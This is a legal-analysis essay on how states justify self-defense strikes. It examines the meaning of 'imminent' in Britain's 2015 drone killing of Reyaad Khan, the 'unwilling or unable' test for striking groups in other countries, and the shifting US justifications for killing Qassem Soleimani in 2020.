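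The word "imminent" came from Matthew Rycroft, Britain's ambassador to the UN, who sent the Article 51 letter the same day. Rycroft (2015), in *Letter dated 7 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative*, told the Security Council that the target was "planning and directing imminent armed attacks" on the United Kingdom. He gave no evidence and did not name Khan. He also argued, as Cameron had not, that action against ISIL in Syria was lawful as collective self-defense of Iraq, because ISIL was already attacking Iraq.

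Jennifer Gibson of the legal charity Reprieve objected that "It can't be both explanations". Carl Gardner replied on the legal blog Head of Legal (2015) that it can, because one strike may defend two countries and each argument depends on its own facts. Gardner was right about the law, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights later agreed. But the committee's *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016) still found a "direct contradiction" between the two accounts. Cameron had told the Commons that the strike was not part of the coalition's campaign against ISIL in Syria, while Rycroft had told the UN that such action defended Iraq.

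The committee gave a political explanation for why Cameron had not mentioned Iraq. By convention, a British government lets the Commons debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. An urgent strike in defense of Britain fitted that exception, while a strike in defense of Iraq would have looked like the Syrian campaign that MPs had not approved. The committee asked ministers about the omission and got no reply.

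Britain justified the strike as both the defense of Iraq and its own self-defense, and the first ground does not depend on imminence. ISIL had been attacking Iraq since 2014, so Britain had only to show that killing Khan was a necessary and proportionate part of ending that attack. To justify the strike as its own self-defense, Britain had to show that an armed attack on it had begun or was imminent. The strike is therefore a weaker precedent for a loose reading of "imminent" than it looks, because a government that did not protest may have accepted only the argument about Iraq.

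Gardner noticed that the argument about defending Iraq also had a weakness, since Khan may have had no part in the fighting there and may have spent his days at a computer encouraging terrorism in Britain. Rycroft wrote only that action against ISIL in Syria was lawful in defense of Iraq, without explaining how killing Khan would help. The government explicitly applied the argument to Khan in a memorandum that December.

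### What the human rights committee could establish

The government gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights most of its explanation in a four-page memorandum, and ministers refused to let their lawyers testify. The government wrote that Khan had shown both intent and capability, that the airstrike was the only feasible way to disrupt his plans, and that an attack "could have become a reality at any moment and without warning". It concluded that the test of imminence was "therefore satisfied".

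Most of these points concern how dangerous Khan was and whether Britain had alternatives. Only the last concerns time, and it is true of almost any active terrorist group.

The committee pressed Michael Fallon, the Defense Secretary, on whether a particular terrorist could count as an imminent threat all the time. Fallon said there was no "hard and fast rule" and agreed that an imminent threat might "exist for some period of time". Jeremy Wright, the Attorney General, told another committee that in the days of the *Caroline* people could probably judge imminence by counting the troops on the horizon. The Bush administration had made much the same argument in 2002.

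In its May 2016 report, the committee agreed with the government that states may defend themselves against armed groups, that ISIL's attacks on Britain were grave enough to be armed attacks, and that "imminence" needs some flexibility when a terrorist can give orders instantly from the other side of the world. It also accepted that the strike was part of the armed conflict in Iraq, which had spread into Syria. But it warned that too flexible a test could make any member of ISIL anywhere a legitimate target. It asked the government to define imminence and to confirm that using force against attacks still at "a very preparatory stage" is unlawful.

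In January 2016, the government told Parliament that when judging whether an attack was imminent, it would probably consider what kind of threat it faced and how soon it might materialize, how likely an attack was, how much harm it would do, and whether anything short of force could prevent it. These factors are close to Bethlehem's list, which Britain endorsed by name a year later. In its formal reply in October 2016, the government added that a state will rarely know exactly where, when and how an attack will come, so it cannot judge imminence "solely on temporal factors".

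The UK government would not explain what law governs a drone strike outside an armed conflict, because it considered the question "hypothetical". Statewatch's *UK* reported that the committee called this unsatisfactory. The question mattered because the committee thought the European Convention on Human Rights would apply to such a strike, and the Convention allows a state to kill only when "absolutely necessary". The legal scholar Nigel White criticized the committee for not fully exploring how this rule relates to a state's right of self-defense.

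Fallon told the committee that Britain would have been justified in striking a training camp in Libya to prevent the 2015 massacre of 30 Britons on a Tunisian beach, if it had known of the plan and had no other way to stop it. That strike would have been easier to justify than the one on Khan, because the government would have known which attack it was preventing.

### What the intelligence showed

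The human rights committee had no access to the intelligence. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may see secret material, examined two assessments of Khan by MI5, the domestic security service, and 25 of the reports behind them. It wrote in *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017) that it had "no doubt" he posed a very serious threat. Over nine months, he and Hussain had encouraged people in several countries to carry out attacks, sent them instructions for making bombs and suggested targets. Khan found others to attack Britain rather than planning to do it himself.

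MI5 wrote in July 2015 that the authorities had disrupted all of these attacks, but that there was "a high risk an attack could occur before we could intervene". Khan could quickly recruit someone and supply a target, and the agencies knew their intelligence had gaps. The committee concluded that the question of imminence centered on the worry that a plot might go undetected, "not on one specific attack about to take place".

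A reader of the Article 51 letter would assume that Britain knew of particular attacks that were about to happen. The committee instead described something closer to a forecast, based on Khan's record, that another plot would come soon and that the police might not find it. The forecast was reasonable, and far better supported than the 2003 estimates of Iraq's weapons. But it would have been just as reasonable a month earlier or later, as long as Khan remained active online.

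The dates support this reading. MI5 finished its first assessment in March 2015, and officials sent a submission to the Foreign Secretary on April 1. Apparently in May, senior ministers agreed that the military should strike if the right opportunity arose. MI5's July review went to senior officials on August 19, and the drone killed Khan two days later. The strike fails the Caroline standard read literally, because a government that planned it for months cannot say it had "no moment for deliberation".

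Approving a strike in advance can be justified, since a drone crew may wait weeks for a target to move away from civilians, but someone still needed to check again in August that the threat was imminent. Fallon said he took advice from his department's lawyers on whether the threshold for lethal force had been met. The published record does not show what they told him about imminence.

The committee could not settle the matter, because Cameron had limited its inquiry to the threat from Khan. The government withheld the submissions to ministers, including the one of April 1. It also withheld material on targeting and the risk to bystanders. The committee called the refusal to hand over the submissions "profoundly disappointing" and said it could not assure Parliament that it had the full facts. A snap election left the committee no time to challenge the cuts the agencies requested, as it normally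 does, so it published the report with all of those cuts made. It took no position on whether the strike was lawful.

### Was the strike justified?

The government's strongest argument is that it lacked alternatives. It knew who Khan was, and he had a long record of organizing attacks, but he was in a city where nobody would arrest him. In Britain, the police could arrest only those of his recruits they found. If the agencies were right about the gaps in their coverage, waiting for evidence of a specific plot meant they would eventually miss one. The Intelligence and Security Committee accepted that Britain had to deal with the threat at its source.

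Critics can answer that the authorities had stopped every known plot without killing Khan. MI5 acknowledged that watching him had allowed it to identify and disrupt "a large number of extremists across the globe", so killing him also removed a source of intelligence. In March 2015 the government's terrorism analysts had warned that killing only Khan or only Hussain would not significantly disrupt their plotting. The July review omitted this warning, and the committee saw no explanation for the omission. An American strike killed Hussain three days after Khan died, and the agencies later described the effect on the network as "immediate and serious". The two strikes together probably reduced the danger, but if the March analysis was right, a British strike on Khan alone would have been harder to defend as necessary.

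Another complaint is that Britain may keep a standing list of people to kill. Ministers refused to say whether it does. Mark Field, a Conservative MP, argued that leaving a person on such a list until he is dead conflicts with the requirement of imminence. He wanted regular checks on whether each person still posed an imminent threat. Genuine checks would meet much of his objection, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they happen.

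O'Connell (2019), in *Self-Defence, Pernicious Doctrines, Peremptory Norms*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Britain abandoned its own practice of treating terrorism as crime, which it had largely followed against the Irish Republican Army in Northern Ireland. The contrast is fair, but British police could make arrests in Belfast but not in Raqqa. She also considers such strikes unlawful without the consent of the country where they take place, and Syria had not consented.

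The government has not shown that Khan's attacks were imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. On the public evidence, they were imminent only if the term can cover a continuing campaign whose next attack nobody has yet identified.

### The Attorney General's speech

Wright defended the wider meaning of imminence in *The modern law of self-defence*, a speech he gave in London on January 11, 2017. He said the real question was less who threatens an attack than "the standards by which we judge whether such an attack is imminent" (quoted in the Law Society of Scotland's *International law evolving to respond to terror threats*, 2017). He adopted Bethlehem's five factors as those standards, and with them the view that a government need not know where or how an attack will come.

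Wright kept to Goldsmith's position that a state may not strike at a remote threat, and denied that Britain claimed a right to use force to prevent a threat from emerging. He also said that force was always a last resort. According to Just Security's *A Must Read Speech*, he said that Britain would still turn first to criminal justice.

The speech did not satisfy the critics. Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* argues that an imminent attack must be specific and identifiable, which would have been hard to show in Khan's case. A commentator in Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* thought Wright had failed to distinguish two very different interpretations of imminence and had left Britain's position less clear than before. The limit on remote threats rules out striking someone who merely might turn to terrorism. But it does little to prevent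 a strike on a man like Khan, whose past plots make another one probable, because none of the five factors sets a date by which the attack must be expected.

### British practice since the strike

On December 2, 2015, the Commons approved strikes on ISIL in Syria. The government reported the new campaign to the Security Council, citing Article 51 and a recent Council resolution, as Security Council Report's *S/2015/928* (2015) notes. British forces could then attack ISIL members in Syria as part of the coalition's war, without claiming that each one was about to attack Britain.

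Britain also helped with American strikes. When an American drone targeted Mohammed Emwazi, the ISIL executioner known as "Jihadi John", in November 2015, Cameron said in *PM statement* (2015) that Britain had been working with the Americans "literally around the clock" to find him. Cameron later kept the Intelligence and Security Committee from investigating that strike because the Americans had made the operational decisions. In February 2016 Fallon let American aircraft use British bases to bomb an ISIL camp in Libya, where Britain did not consider itself at war.

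The government kept its legal advice on Khan secret. Rights Watch (UK) asked for it the day after Cameron's statement, and the journalist Jenna Corderoy asked for the related correspondence a day later. The Upper Tribunal decided their appeals in *Corderoy & Anor v The Information Commissioner & Ors* (2017). The judges rejected the government's blanket claim that an exemption for the security services covered the advice but still refused to order its release, according to Rights Watch (UK)'s *Upper tribunal rejects the uk government's blanket national security claim*. When the campaign group Drone Wars appealed for information about British operations against ISIL, the Ministry of Defence gave it a 50-paragraph witness statement with all but 15 paragraphs blacked out.

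## When may a state strike a group inside a country that has not attacked it?

Britain killed Reyaad Khan in Syria, which had not attacked Britain or agreed to the strike. Governments that bomb an armed group in such a country usually argue that the country is unwilling or unable to stop the group itself, which lawyers call the "unwilling or unable" test. States disagree about whether this test is law. A generous count on the website Lawfare lists ten states that have openly endorsed it, while Brazil, China and Mexico are among those that reject it.

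### Where force may go and when it may begin

The UN Charter bans force between states, so a government that bombs a group abroad must justify itself to the country whose territory it hits. Christian Tams, in his chapter of *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* by O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019), calls this an "asymmetry" because the state is fighting a group under rules written for states. Governments once offered other justifications, such as hot pursuit across a border, but Tams finds that self-defense is now almost the only one they use. Some lawyers think a strike aimed solely at the group is not force against the host country if it goes no further than defense strictly requires. A Just Security analysis of strikes on drug cartels treats the opposite view as the prevailing one.

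The imminence requirement governs when a state may begin to use force, while the unwilling or unable test governs where it may do so. A state that expects its neighbor's army to invade at dawn must show imminence, but the test does not apply because the state would be striking the attacker's own territory. If a group across the border is already firing on the state, the attack has begun and the state does not have to show imminence, but it must meet the test to strike the group there.

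If a group in a weak but friendly country is preparing its first attack, a government that strikes the group needs both arguments. If other states accept both, the government may bomb that country, which has attacked no one, before the group has carried out any attack.

On February 14, 2019, Jaish-e-Mohammad, a militant group based in Pakistan, carried out a suicide attack on India. Twelve days later, India bombed one of the group's camps at Balakot, inside Pakistan. India's Foreign Secretary cited intelligence that the group was training bombers for further attacks and called a preemptive strike necessary "in the face of imminent danger". He also complained that Pakistan had done nothing concrete about the camps.

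The two arguments also reinforce each other. A flexible reading of imminence lets a government consider whether it will have another chance to stop the attack. It will have fewer chances if the host country cannot arrest anyone, so the host's weakness helps to show both that the attack is imminent and that the striking state may cross the border.

### What the test requires

Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, found that states and scholars had said almost nothing about what the test requires, and thought this undercut its legitimacy. In her reconstruction, a state that wants to strike should first ask the host country for consent. It should also assess whether the host can deal with the group, and give it time to do so. If the host offers to send police into the valley where the group is hiding, the victim state has to consider whether they could get there and then wait a reasonable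 time for them to try.

These steps work better after an attack than before one. A government that can wait weeks for the host's police will find it hard to argue that an attack is imminent, and if one is imminent, there may be no time to wait. Asking the host for help can also warn the target. The United States did not tell Pakistan before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Harold Koh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, defended the raid under principles he had set out a year earlier, which included the host's willingness and ability to suppress the threat.

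Deeks also acknowledged that she had "found no cases in which states clearly assert" that they follow the test because the law requires it. A critic pointed this out in *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015), and objected that other scholars were citing her article as their only authority for state practice. By then governments had begun to invoke the test openly over Syria.

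### The Syria letters

On September 23, 2014, the United States reported to the Security Council that it was bombing ISIL in Syria. It wrote that states must be able to defend themselves when the host government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks". Canada, Turkey and Australia sent letters with similar wording in 2015.

Other members of the coalition were more careful. Germany, in December 2015, and Belgium, in June 2016, wrote that ISIL had occupied a part of Syria that the Syrian government did not effectively control. This claim is narrower because it would not permit a strike on a country that governs its own territory but tolerates a terrorist group there. France, Denmark and Norway invoked self-defense without explaining why they did not need Syria's consent. Britain's letters, including the one about Khan, did not expressly mention the test,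 although David Cameron told Parliament that the Syrian government was "unwilling and/or unable" to stop ISIL's attacks.

Syria protested that Article 51 did not allow military action on its territory without its cooperation. Ecuador pointed out that Syria had repeatedly offered to cooperate. The coalition never asked for Syria's consent, although Deeks's test made asking one of the first steps. The coalition therefore had a much better case that Syria was unable to stop ISIL than that it was unwilling.

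The letters are good evidence of what these governments thought about crossing a border, but weaker evidence on imminence, because Iraq was already under attack and had asked for help. The United States made a more forward-looking claim when it said it had struck the Khorasan Group, al-Qaeda members in Syria, to address "terrorist threats" to itself and its allies.

### Counting the supporters

In *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, Chachko and Deeks (2016) collected statements and incidents going back to 1945, and the list now has entries up to 2019. They count ten states as explicit supporters of the test: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They count Belgium, Iran and South Africa as implicit supporters, and Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico as objectors. They classify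 ten entries as ambiguous, including one that covers a group of Arab states.

Chachko and Deeks classified each state by the closest it ever came to endorsing the test, even if it later reversed itself. They count Russia as an explicit supporter because of Vladimir Putin's 2002 statements about Chechen rebels in Georgia, although in 2014 Russia called it an act of aggression for the United States to strike in Syria without Syria's consent or a Security Council decision. Iran also objected to the American strikes. South Africa's entry is based on the apartheid government's raids on its neighbors in the 1970s and 1980s. The Czech defense ministry approved of the idea behind the test but was "not sure" whether it was part of customary law.

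The survey applies a stricter rule to objectors. It leaves out states that criticized others for relying on the test but had already used force in similar circumstances themselves. It discloses these choices, and the method suits a list of every state that has ever used the argument. But a new custom requires states to hold a consistent view of the law, and fewer than thirteen do. Even counting every Arab state in the group entry, the survey covers fewer than 40 of the UN's 193 members.

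### The meeting of February 2021

Mexico tried to get more states to take a position. On February 24, 2021, it convened an informal online meeting of the Security Council, open to all UN members, on self-defense against armed groups. Another 33 states spoke, for about three minutes each. Adil Haque, a law professor writing in Just Security, sorted their statements as follows.

| Position | States |
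|---|---|
| No force against a group without the host country's consent | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |
| Force allowed if the host has no authority or control left in the area | Austria |
| Broad right of self-defense against groups abroad | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Hard to classify | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St. Vincent and the Grenadines |
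| Silent on the question or unclear | 13 others |

The sorting involves some judgment. Haque could not tell what Vietnam's position was, for example, but Tsagourias lists it among the opponents.

The nine supporters of a broad right did not all support the same rule. Australia said a state may act against a group involved in an "actual or imminent armed attack" if the host state is unwilling or unable to prevent it. Estonia, the Netherlands and Britain also required an actual or imminent attack. The United States mentioned necessity and proportionality but not imminence. The next day it bombed facilities in Syria used by Iraqi militias, and did not claim to be stopping an imminent attack. Haque considers the American position extreme even among the supporters.

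Russia took a middle position. It accepted that a terrorist attack can be grave enough to trigger Article 51, but said that a state must seek the host's consent if the host is doing all it can and is open to cooperation. Under its view, the state would have to ask even if the two governments had poor relations. That condition would have ruled out much of what the coalition did in Syria, if the Syrian government was really willing to cooperate.

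The *Chair's summary of the Arria-formula meeting of the Security Council* (Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations, 2021) concludes that there was no common view, though most speakers agreed that other states' silence does not amount to acceptance of a self-defense claim.

### Objections and replies

Mexico's Permanent Mission to the United Nations set out the case against the test more fully in January 2025, in *Mexico's position paper on the interpretation and application of Article 51*. It argued that Article 51 covers only attacks by a state, or by a group whose acts the law attributes to a state. Dire Tladi, who had criticized Bethlehem on this point, also reads self-defense as a matter between states. According to Marxsen and Peters in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, Tladi concludes that self-defense against an "innocent" state is unlawful.

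The text of Article 51 is less clear than Mexico claimed. It requires the victim to be a UN member but does not say who the attacker must be, as France observed at the 2021 meeting. Mexico also overstated its support from the International Court of Justice. It cited the 2005 Congo judgment as confirming that a state may not strike a group abroad without the host's consent or Security Council authorization, but the Court had left open whether a state may act in self-defense against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. The wording of the Court's 2004 opinion on the Israeli barrier supports Mexico's position better.

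Mexico's complaint that the "unwilling or unable" test is vague and falls mainly on weak and postcolonial states has historical support. South Africa used reasoning similar to the test to justify attacking the African National Congress in Botswana and Lesotho, and Portugal blamed the neighbors of its African colonies for harboring rebels. The "unable" half of the test is more troubling, because a poor government may lose part of its protection against force through no fault of its own. Mexico also said that "non-state actor" could describe almost any group, which in principle includes a drug gang or an AI company.

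John Bellinger, the Bush administration's legal adviser, answered critics in 2006 by asking what else a state should do if terrorists are plotting against its civilians from a country that will not or cannot act. Morgan's *The Right of Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2020) argues that customary international law has come to allow force in such cases, and that the requirements of necessity and proportionality protect the host country. These requirements offer some protection, since force is not necessary if the host can stop the group, but the state that wants to strike usually decides whether the host can.

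The evidence for a new custom also depends on whether states' silence counts as acceptance. Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021 and noted that the UN does not circulate the letters to all members. Small missions lack the staff to find and answer them. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions on custom, silence can show acceptance only if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. This objection to relying on silence is strong for obscure letters but weaker for the bombing of Syria, which every government knew about. Mexico also drew on the scholars Olivier Corten, Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope to argue that the letters vary too much in their reasoning to establish a rule. The differences between the American and German letters support this argument.

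Tsagourias rejects both the unwilling or unable test and the view that only states can commit armed attacks. If a state had to be behind the attack, he argues, Israel could not have invoked self-defense after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, because no state controlled Hamas. He also finds that the test has no agreed criteria and does not explain why the host country must tolerate force on its territory. In his account, self-defense is an independent right that arises from an armed attack, whoever carries it out. A strike on the group still infringes the host's sovereignty, he argues, but the law of state responsibility excuses the infringement as incidental to lawful self-defense.

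This argument explains better than the test does why the attacker's identity should not matter. It is less persuasive about the host state, which bears the damage even though it may have done nothing wrong. The argument also assumes that the group has already carried out an armed attack, so it does not by itself support striking a group that is only planning one.

### Recent strikes

The United States has kept using the test since the campaign against ISIL. In August 2022 it told the Security Council that it had struck militias in Syria after non-military options "proved inadequate", and that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop them. In September 2025 it began attacking boats it said were carrying drugs. According to FindLaw, President Trump justified the first attack as self-defense and cited the "inability or lack of cooperation of other countries". This wording resembles the test, although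 the target was a vessel rather than a camp on another country's soil.

The killing of Héctor Guerrero, the leader of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, on June 12, 2026, had a different legal basis from the other examples. Trump said the United States had coordinated the strike with Venezuela. Venezuela called it a combined operation, and its information ministry said Guerrero was "neutralized" during clashes with criminal groups, as Martinez and Ward (2026) reported in *US strike kills leader of Venezuela’s Tren de Aragua gang*. If Venezuela agreed to the strike, the United States did not need to show that Venezuela was unwilling or unable to act.

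In *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) ask whether that consent was freely given, since American forces had removed Venezuela's president and Trump had said of the country that "we're in charge". They also note that almost all experts reject the idea that drug trafficking is an armed attack, so if the consent was invalid, the United States would have no claim of self-defense.

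Crootof (2026), in *Consent is Not Enough for U.S. Military Activities in Latin America*, argues that even valid consent cannot authorize force that the consenting state could not lawfully use itself. Unless Venezuela was in an armed conflict with the gang, human rights law allowed it to kill Guerrero only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. This imminence test is stricter than the one governments debate under Article 51 because it depends on what Guerrero was about to do when the strike hit him, not on what his gang might do later.

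## How did the United States justify killing Qassem Soleimani in 2020?

Early on January 3, 2020, an American drone strike on two cars near Baghdad's airport killed ten people. One was Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who commanded the Qods Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad and supports allied militias. President Donald Trump said that day that Soleimani had been plotting imminent attacks on Americans. Five days later, the United States justified the strike to the Security Council by citing attacks that had already happened, and did not use the word "imminent".

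Soleimani was a state official, unlike Reyaad Khan and the targets of earlier American drone strikes, who belonged to armed groups. In *Use of armed drones for targeted killings*, Agnès Callamard (2020), the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, described the strike on him as the first time a state's armed drone had targeted a high-level foreign official in a third country. She thought Western governments would surely have treated a similar strike on one of their own military leaders as an act of war.

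### The week before the strike

In late 2019, Iran-backed militias fired rockets at Iraqi bases housing American troops, who were there at Iraq's request to fight ISIL. On December 27, a rocket attack on a base near Kirkuk killed an American contractor and injured four US service members. The United States blamed Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia, and two days later bombed five of its sites in Iraq and Syria, reportedly killing more than twenty people. On December 31, the militia's supporters tried to storm the US embassy in Baghdad and damaged the compound. Trump tweeted that Iran would "pay a very BIG PRICE", according to *U.S. Drone Strike in Iraq Kills Iranian Military Leader Qasem Soleimani* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2020). The Bush and Obama administrations had reportedly both considered killing Soleimani but decided against it because of the possible consequences.

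The drone strike also killed Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, who led Kata'ib Hezbollah and was deputy head of the Popular Mobilization Forces, the Iraqi state's umbrella organization for militias. The United States had therefore killed an Iraqi official as well as an Iranian one.

### Where the word "imminent" appears

The U.S. government made its case for killing Soleimani in three formal documents. It sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 January 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), and sent Congress the White House's *Notice on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*. Justice Department lawyers wrote the third document, the Office of Legal Counsel's *January 2020 Airstrike in Iraq Against Qassem Soleimani* (2020). Just Security's *Compilation of States’ Reactions to U.S. and Iranian Uses of Force* (2020) collects American officials'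 public statements from January 2020.

| Date | Source | Reason given | "Imminent"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2 (Washington time) | Pentagon press release | Soleimani was "actively developing plans" for attacks; the strike would deter Iran | No |
| January 3 | Trump | Soleimani was plotting attacks, and "we caught him in the act" | Yes |
| January 3 | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo | The strike disrupted a plot and would deter further aggression | Yes |
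| January 8 | Article 51 letter | An "escalating series of armed attacks" by Iran and its militias | No |
| January 13 | Trump | The attack was imminent, but "it doesn't really matter because of his horrible past!" | Yes, but beside the point |
| January 31 (public on February 14) | Notice to Congress | Past attacks were sufficient justification | Only about the president's powers under the US Constitution |
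| March 10 (released in July 2021) | Justice Department opinion | Mostly US law; repeats "actively developing plans" | Not in the released text |

The Pentagon first said that Soleimani was "actively developing plans", but gave no date for an attack. Planning operations was his job, so this was probably true for most of his career. The next morning, Pompeo went further and said an attack had been imminent, but he named no target. On January 5, an interviewer asked him whether the attack had really been that imminent. Pompeo answered that the president had made the right decision, and cited the contractor's death and intelligence about future risk. When the interviewer asked him to choose between Soleimani's record and an imminent threat, he said "it's never one thing".

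Trump then said that Soleimani had been planning to bomb four American embassies. Two days later, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he had never seen specific intelligence of such a plan. Callamard cites reporting that officials believed, more vaguely, that Soleimani intended to escalate hostilities, possibly with attacks on diplomatic and military sites.

The notice to Congress moved furthest from the imminence requirement. In it, the White House wrote that a threat of further attack had existed, but that the earlier attacks "justified sufficiently" acting in self-defense. Eliot Engel, who chaired the House committee that published the notice, called it a "spurious, after-the-fact explanation", according to The Hill's *Trump administration outlines legal justification for Soleimani strike*.

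The Pentagon's General Counsel gave the fullest defense of the killing in a speech at Brigham Young University, published as *DOD General Counsel Remarks at BYU Law School*. He called the question of imminence a "red herring" because armed attacks by Iran "already had occurred and were expected to occur again". He maintained that the United States may also act against an imminent attack, but said it did not need that argument here.

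On July 16, 2021, the Justice Department released its opinion on the strike (Anderson 2021, *Justice Department Releases OLC Memo on Soleimani Strike*). The government had redacted so much of it that the absence of "imminent" from the remaining text proves little. The opinion mainly addresses whether Trump needed approval from Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel also recorded a political aim. Trump's advisers had told him that deterring the Qods Force could produce a "strategic de-escalation" with Iran.

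The United States seems to have retreated from claiming an imminent attack because its lawyers did not want to commit themselves to a claim that the Defense Secretary could not support. Secrecy is a more innocent explanation but a less likely one. Proving that an attack is imminent may expose a government's spies, whereas past attacks are public knowledge. But the United States could have asserted an imminent attack without giving evidence, as Britain did in its letter about Khan.

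Just Security's *Time for the Biden Administration to Disavow the Dangerous Soleimani Legal Opinions* (2022) warned that future presidents could still use the legal opinions behind the strike. In 2026, Trump's second administration dropped a claim of imminence while defending its war on Iran. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) compares this to the first Trump administration's retreat from its imminence claim about Soleimani.

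### How past attacks become a continuing attack

The government's later case relied on the accumulation of events, the argument that several smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack. Lawyers use it partly to show that the attacks were grave enough to qualify. For example, a dozen rocket attacks in two months may together be an armed attack, even though a single rocket that damages a runway may be too minor to count as one.

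The argument also affects timing, because it can remove the need to show imminence. Each rocket attack on an Iraqi base was over in minutes. If each attack is treated separately, none was under way on the night of the drone strike, and the United States could use force only if another was imminent. But if the attacks form a single campaign, the armed attack continues through the quiet days between them, and the victim may use force to end it without showing that another rocket attack is imminent.

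A government that claims to be responding to a continuing campaign of attacks need not show that the next attack is near, but it should still have to show that one is likely. During a pause, the campaign is continuing only if more attacks will follow. The Pentagon's General Counsel accepted this requirement when he said that more attacks were expected, but the White House told Congress that the past attacks were enough by themselves. Read literally, the White House's position would let a state strike an enemy that had permanently stopped attacking. Callamard objected that it would permit retaliation even when there was nothing to prevent.

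International law prohibits armed reprisals, meaning force used after an attack is over to punish or deter the attacker. Just Security's *U.S. Legal Defense of the Soleimani Strike at the United Nations* (2020) argues that the American letter described a reprisal. On this view, "an ongoing series of attacks is not an ongoing attack", so once an attack ends, the victim has to turn to negotiation, the Security Council and military preparation unless another attack is imminent. The article calls the American explanation "a confession" because the United States wrote that it had acted to "deter" Iran.

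That criticism is a little harsh, because a defender may hope to deter its enemy while also stopping an attack, and the United States said it also wanted to reduce the militias' ability to attack. Assessing the right to self-defense afresh after every rocket would also help an attacker who fires one a week. Just Security acknowledges the view that the law should favor a victim whom the aggressor has left uncertain, but replies that this cannot justify force in Iraq, which the United States had not accused of any unlawful attack.

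The rocket attacks plausibly form a series. They began by November 9 and continued until December 27, and militias with the same sponsor launched them at the same kind of target. But the US letter also listed a Navy surveillance drone that Iran shot down in June 2019, an Iranian drone that threatened the USS *Boxer* in July, and attacks on commercial ships and on Saudi Arabia. The *Boxer* incident was a threat rather than an attack, and none of the other countries had asked the United States to defend them against Iran. These additions made the series look less like a single campaign. Callamard saw only separate incidents, unrelated in time or even in target.

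The case law is of limited help because the International Court of Justice considered such a series of incidents in *Oil Platforms* but did not find that it amounted to an armed attack.

Iran's response shows the problem with using completed attacks to justify self-defense. On January 8 it fired sixteen ballistic missiles at American forces on bases in Iraq. Nobody died, but the Pentagon later reported brain injuries among more than a hundred troops. Iran told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense against the strike on Soleimani, which had ended five days earlier, and mentioned no further American attack to stop. If completed attacks are enough to justify force, Iran's claim is hard to distinguish from the American one. Callamard found both strikes unlawful.

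### Did the United States have to strike?

The General Counsel argued that Iran had kept up its aggression after a muted American response to the loss of the drone in June. He said more attacks were highly likely without a military response to "restore deterrence".

This supports acting against the militias, but it doesn't explain why the United States had to kill Soleimani that night, when it had already answered the contractor's death with air strikes on December 29. Pompeo said it had become clear during January 2 that "we were going to have this opportunity" to disrupt the plot. That may have been the last chance to hit Soleimani for some time. Under Bethlehem's factors, the risk of losing an opportunity to act can count toward imminence, but the government never showed that this was also its last chance to stop an attack. As Callamard pointed out, killing a leader differs from destroying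 the rockets or stopping the people who will fire them, because the attack may go ahead without him. Trump's remark that the killing "should have been done 20 years ago" is also hard to reconcile with a sudden emergency.

If Trump and Pompeo were right about an imminent plot, the case for necessity would be much stronger. The United States would still have to show that it could not have asked Iraq for help or waited and struck Soleimani somewhere else.

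### Was Iran responsible for the militias?

To justify killing an Iranian general as self-defense against Iran, the United States had to attribute the rocket attacks to Iran. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that giving an armed group weapons or other support is not itself an armed attack. According to Just Security, a militia's attack counts as Iran's only if Iran ordered, directed or effectively controlled it. Callamard used the somewhat looser test of "overall control" over the group, which comes from the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

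In its letter to the Security Council, the United States called the militias "Iran-supported" and "Qods Force-backed", descriptions that don't meet either test. Pompeo went further, telling the press that Soleimani had "directed and orchestrated" the attack that killed the contractor. Evidence of that would have answered the objection for the most serious incident. But the Office of Legal Counsel wrote only that the militias "sometimes act under the direction of" the Qods Force, which leaves open who directed them on December 27. Iran denied responsibility for any of the attacks in Iraq, and its Mission to the United Nations, in a later letter, called the alleged series of armed attacks "an absolute fabrication".

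The downing of the Navy drone needed no such link, because Iran admitted shooting it down, though it said the aircraft had entered its airspace. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack. Few other states agree, and shooting down an unmanned aircraft would probably not be grave enough to meet the Court's test. Even if it were, the incident was more than six months old by the time of the strike.

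Two days before the strike, Anderson (2020) noted in *The Law and Consequences of the Recent Airstrikes in Iraq* that the militia Kata'ib Hezbollah was officially part of Iraq's security forces. Formally, then, a branch of the Iraqi state had fired on Americans who were in Iraq at its invitation. Callamard conceded that one could therefore argue that Iraqi forces fired first, but the United States did not make that argument.

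### Iraq's lack of consent

Iraq had invited American troops to fight ISIL but had not agreed to this strike. On January 5 its parliament voted to expel the troops, and the Iraqi Government (2020) protested to the Security Council about "a serious violation of the sovereignty of Iraq". The government had repeatedly asked the United States and Iran not to fight each other on Iraqi soil.

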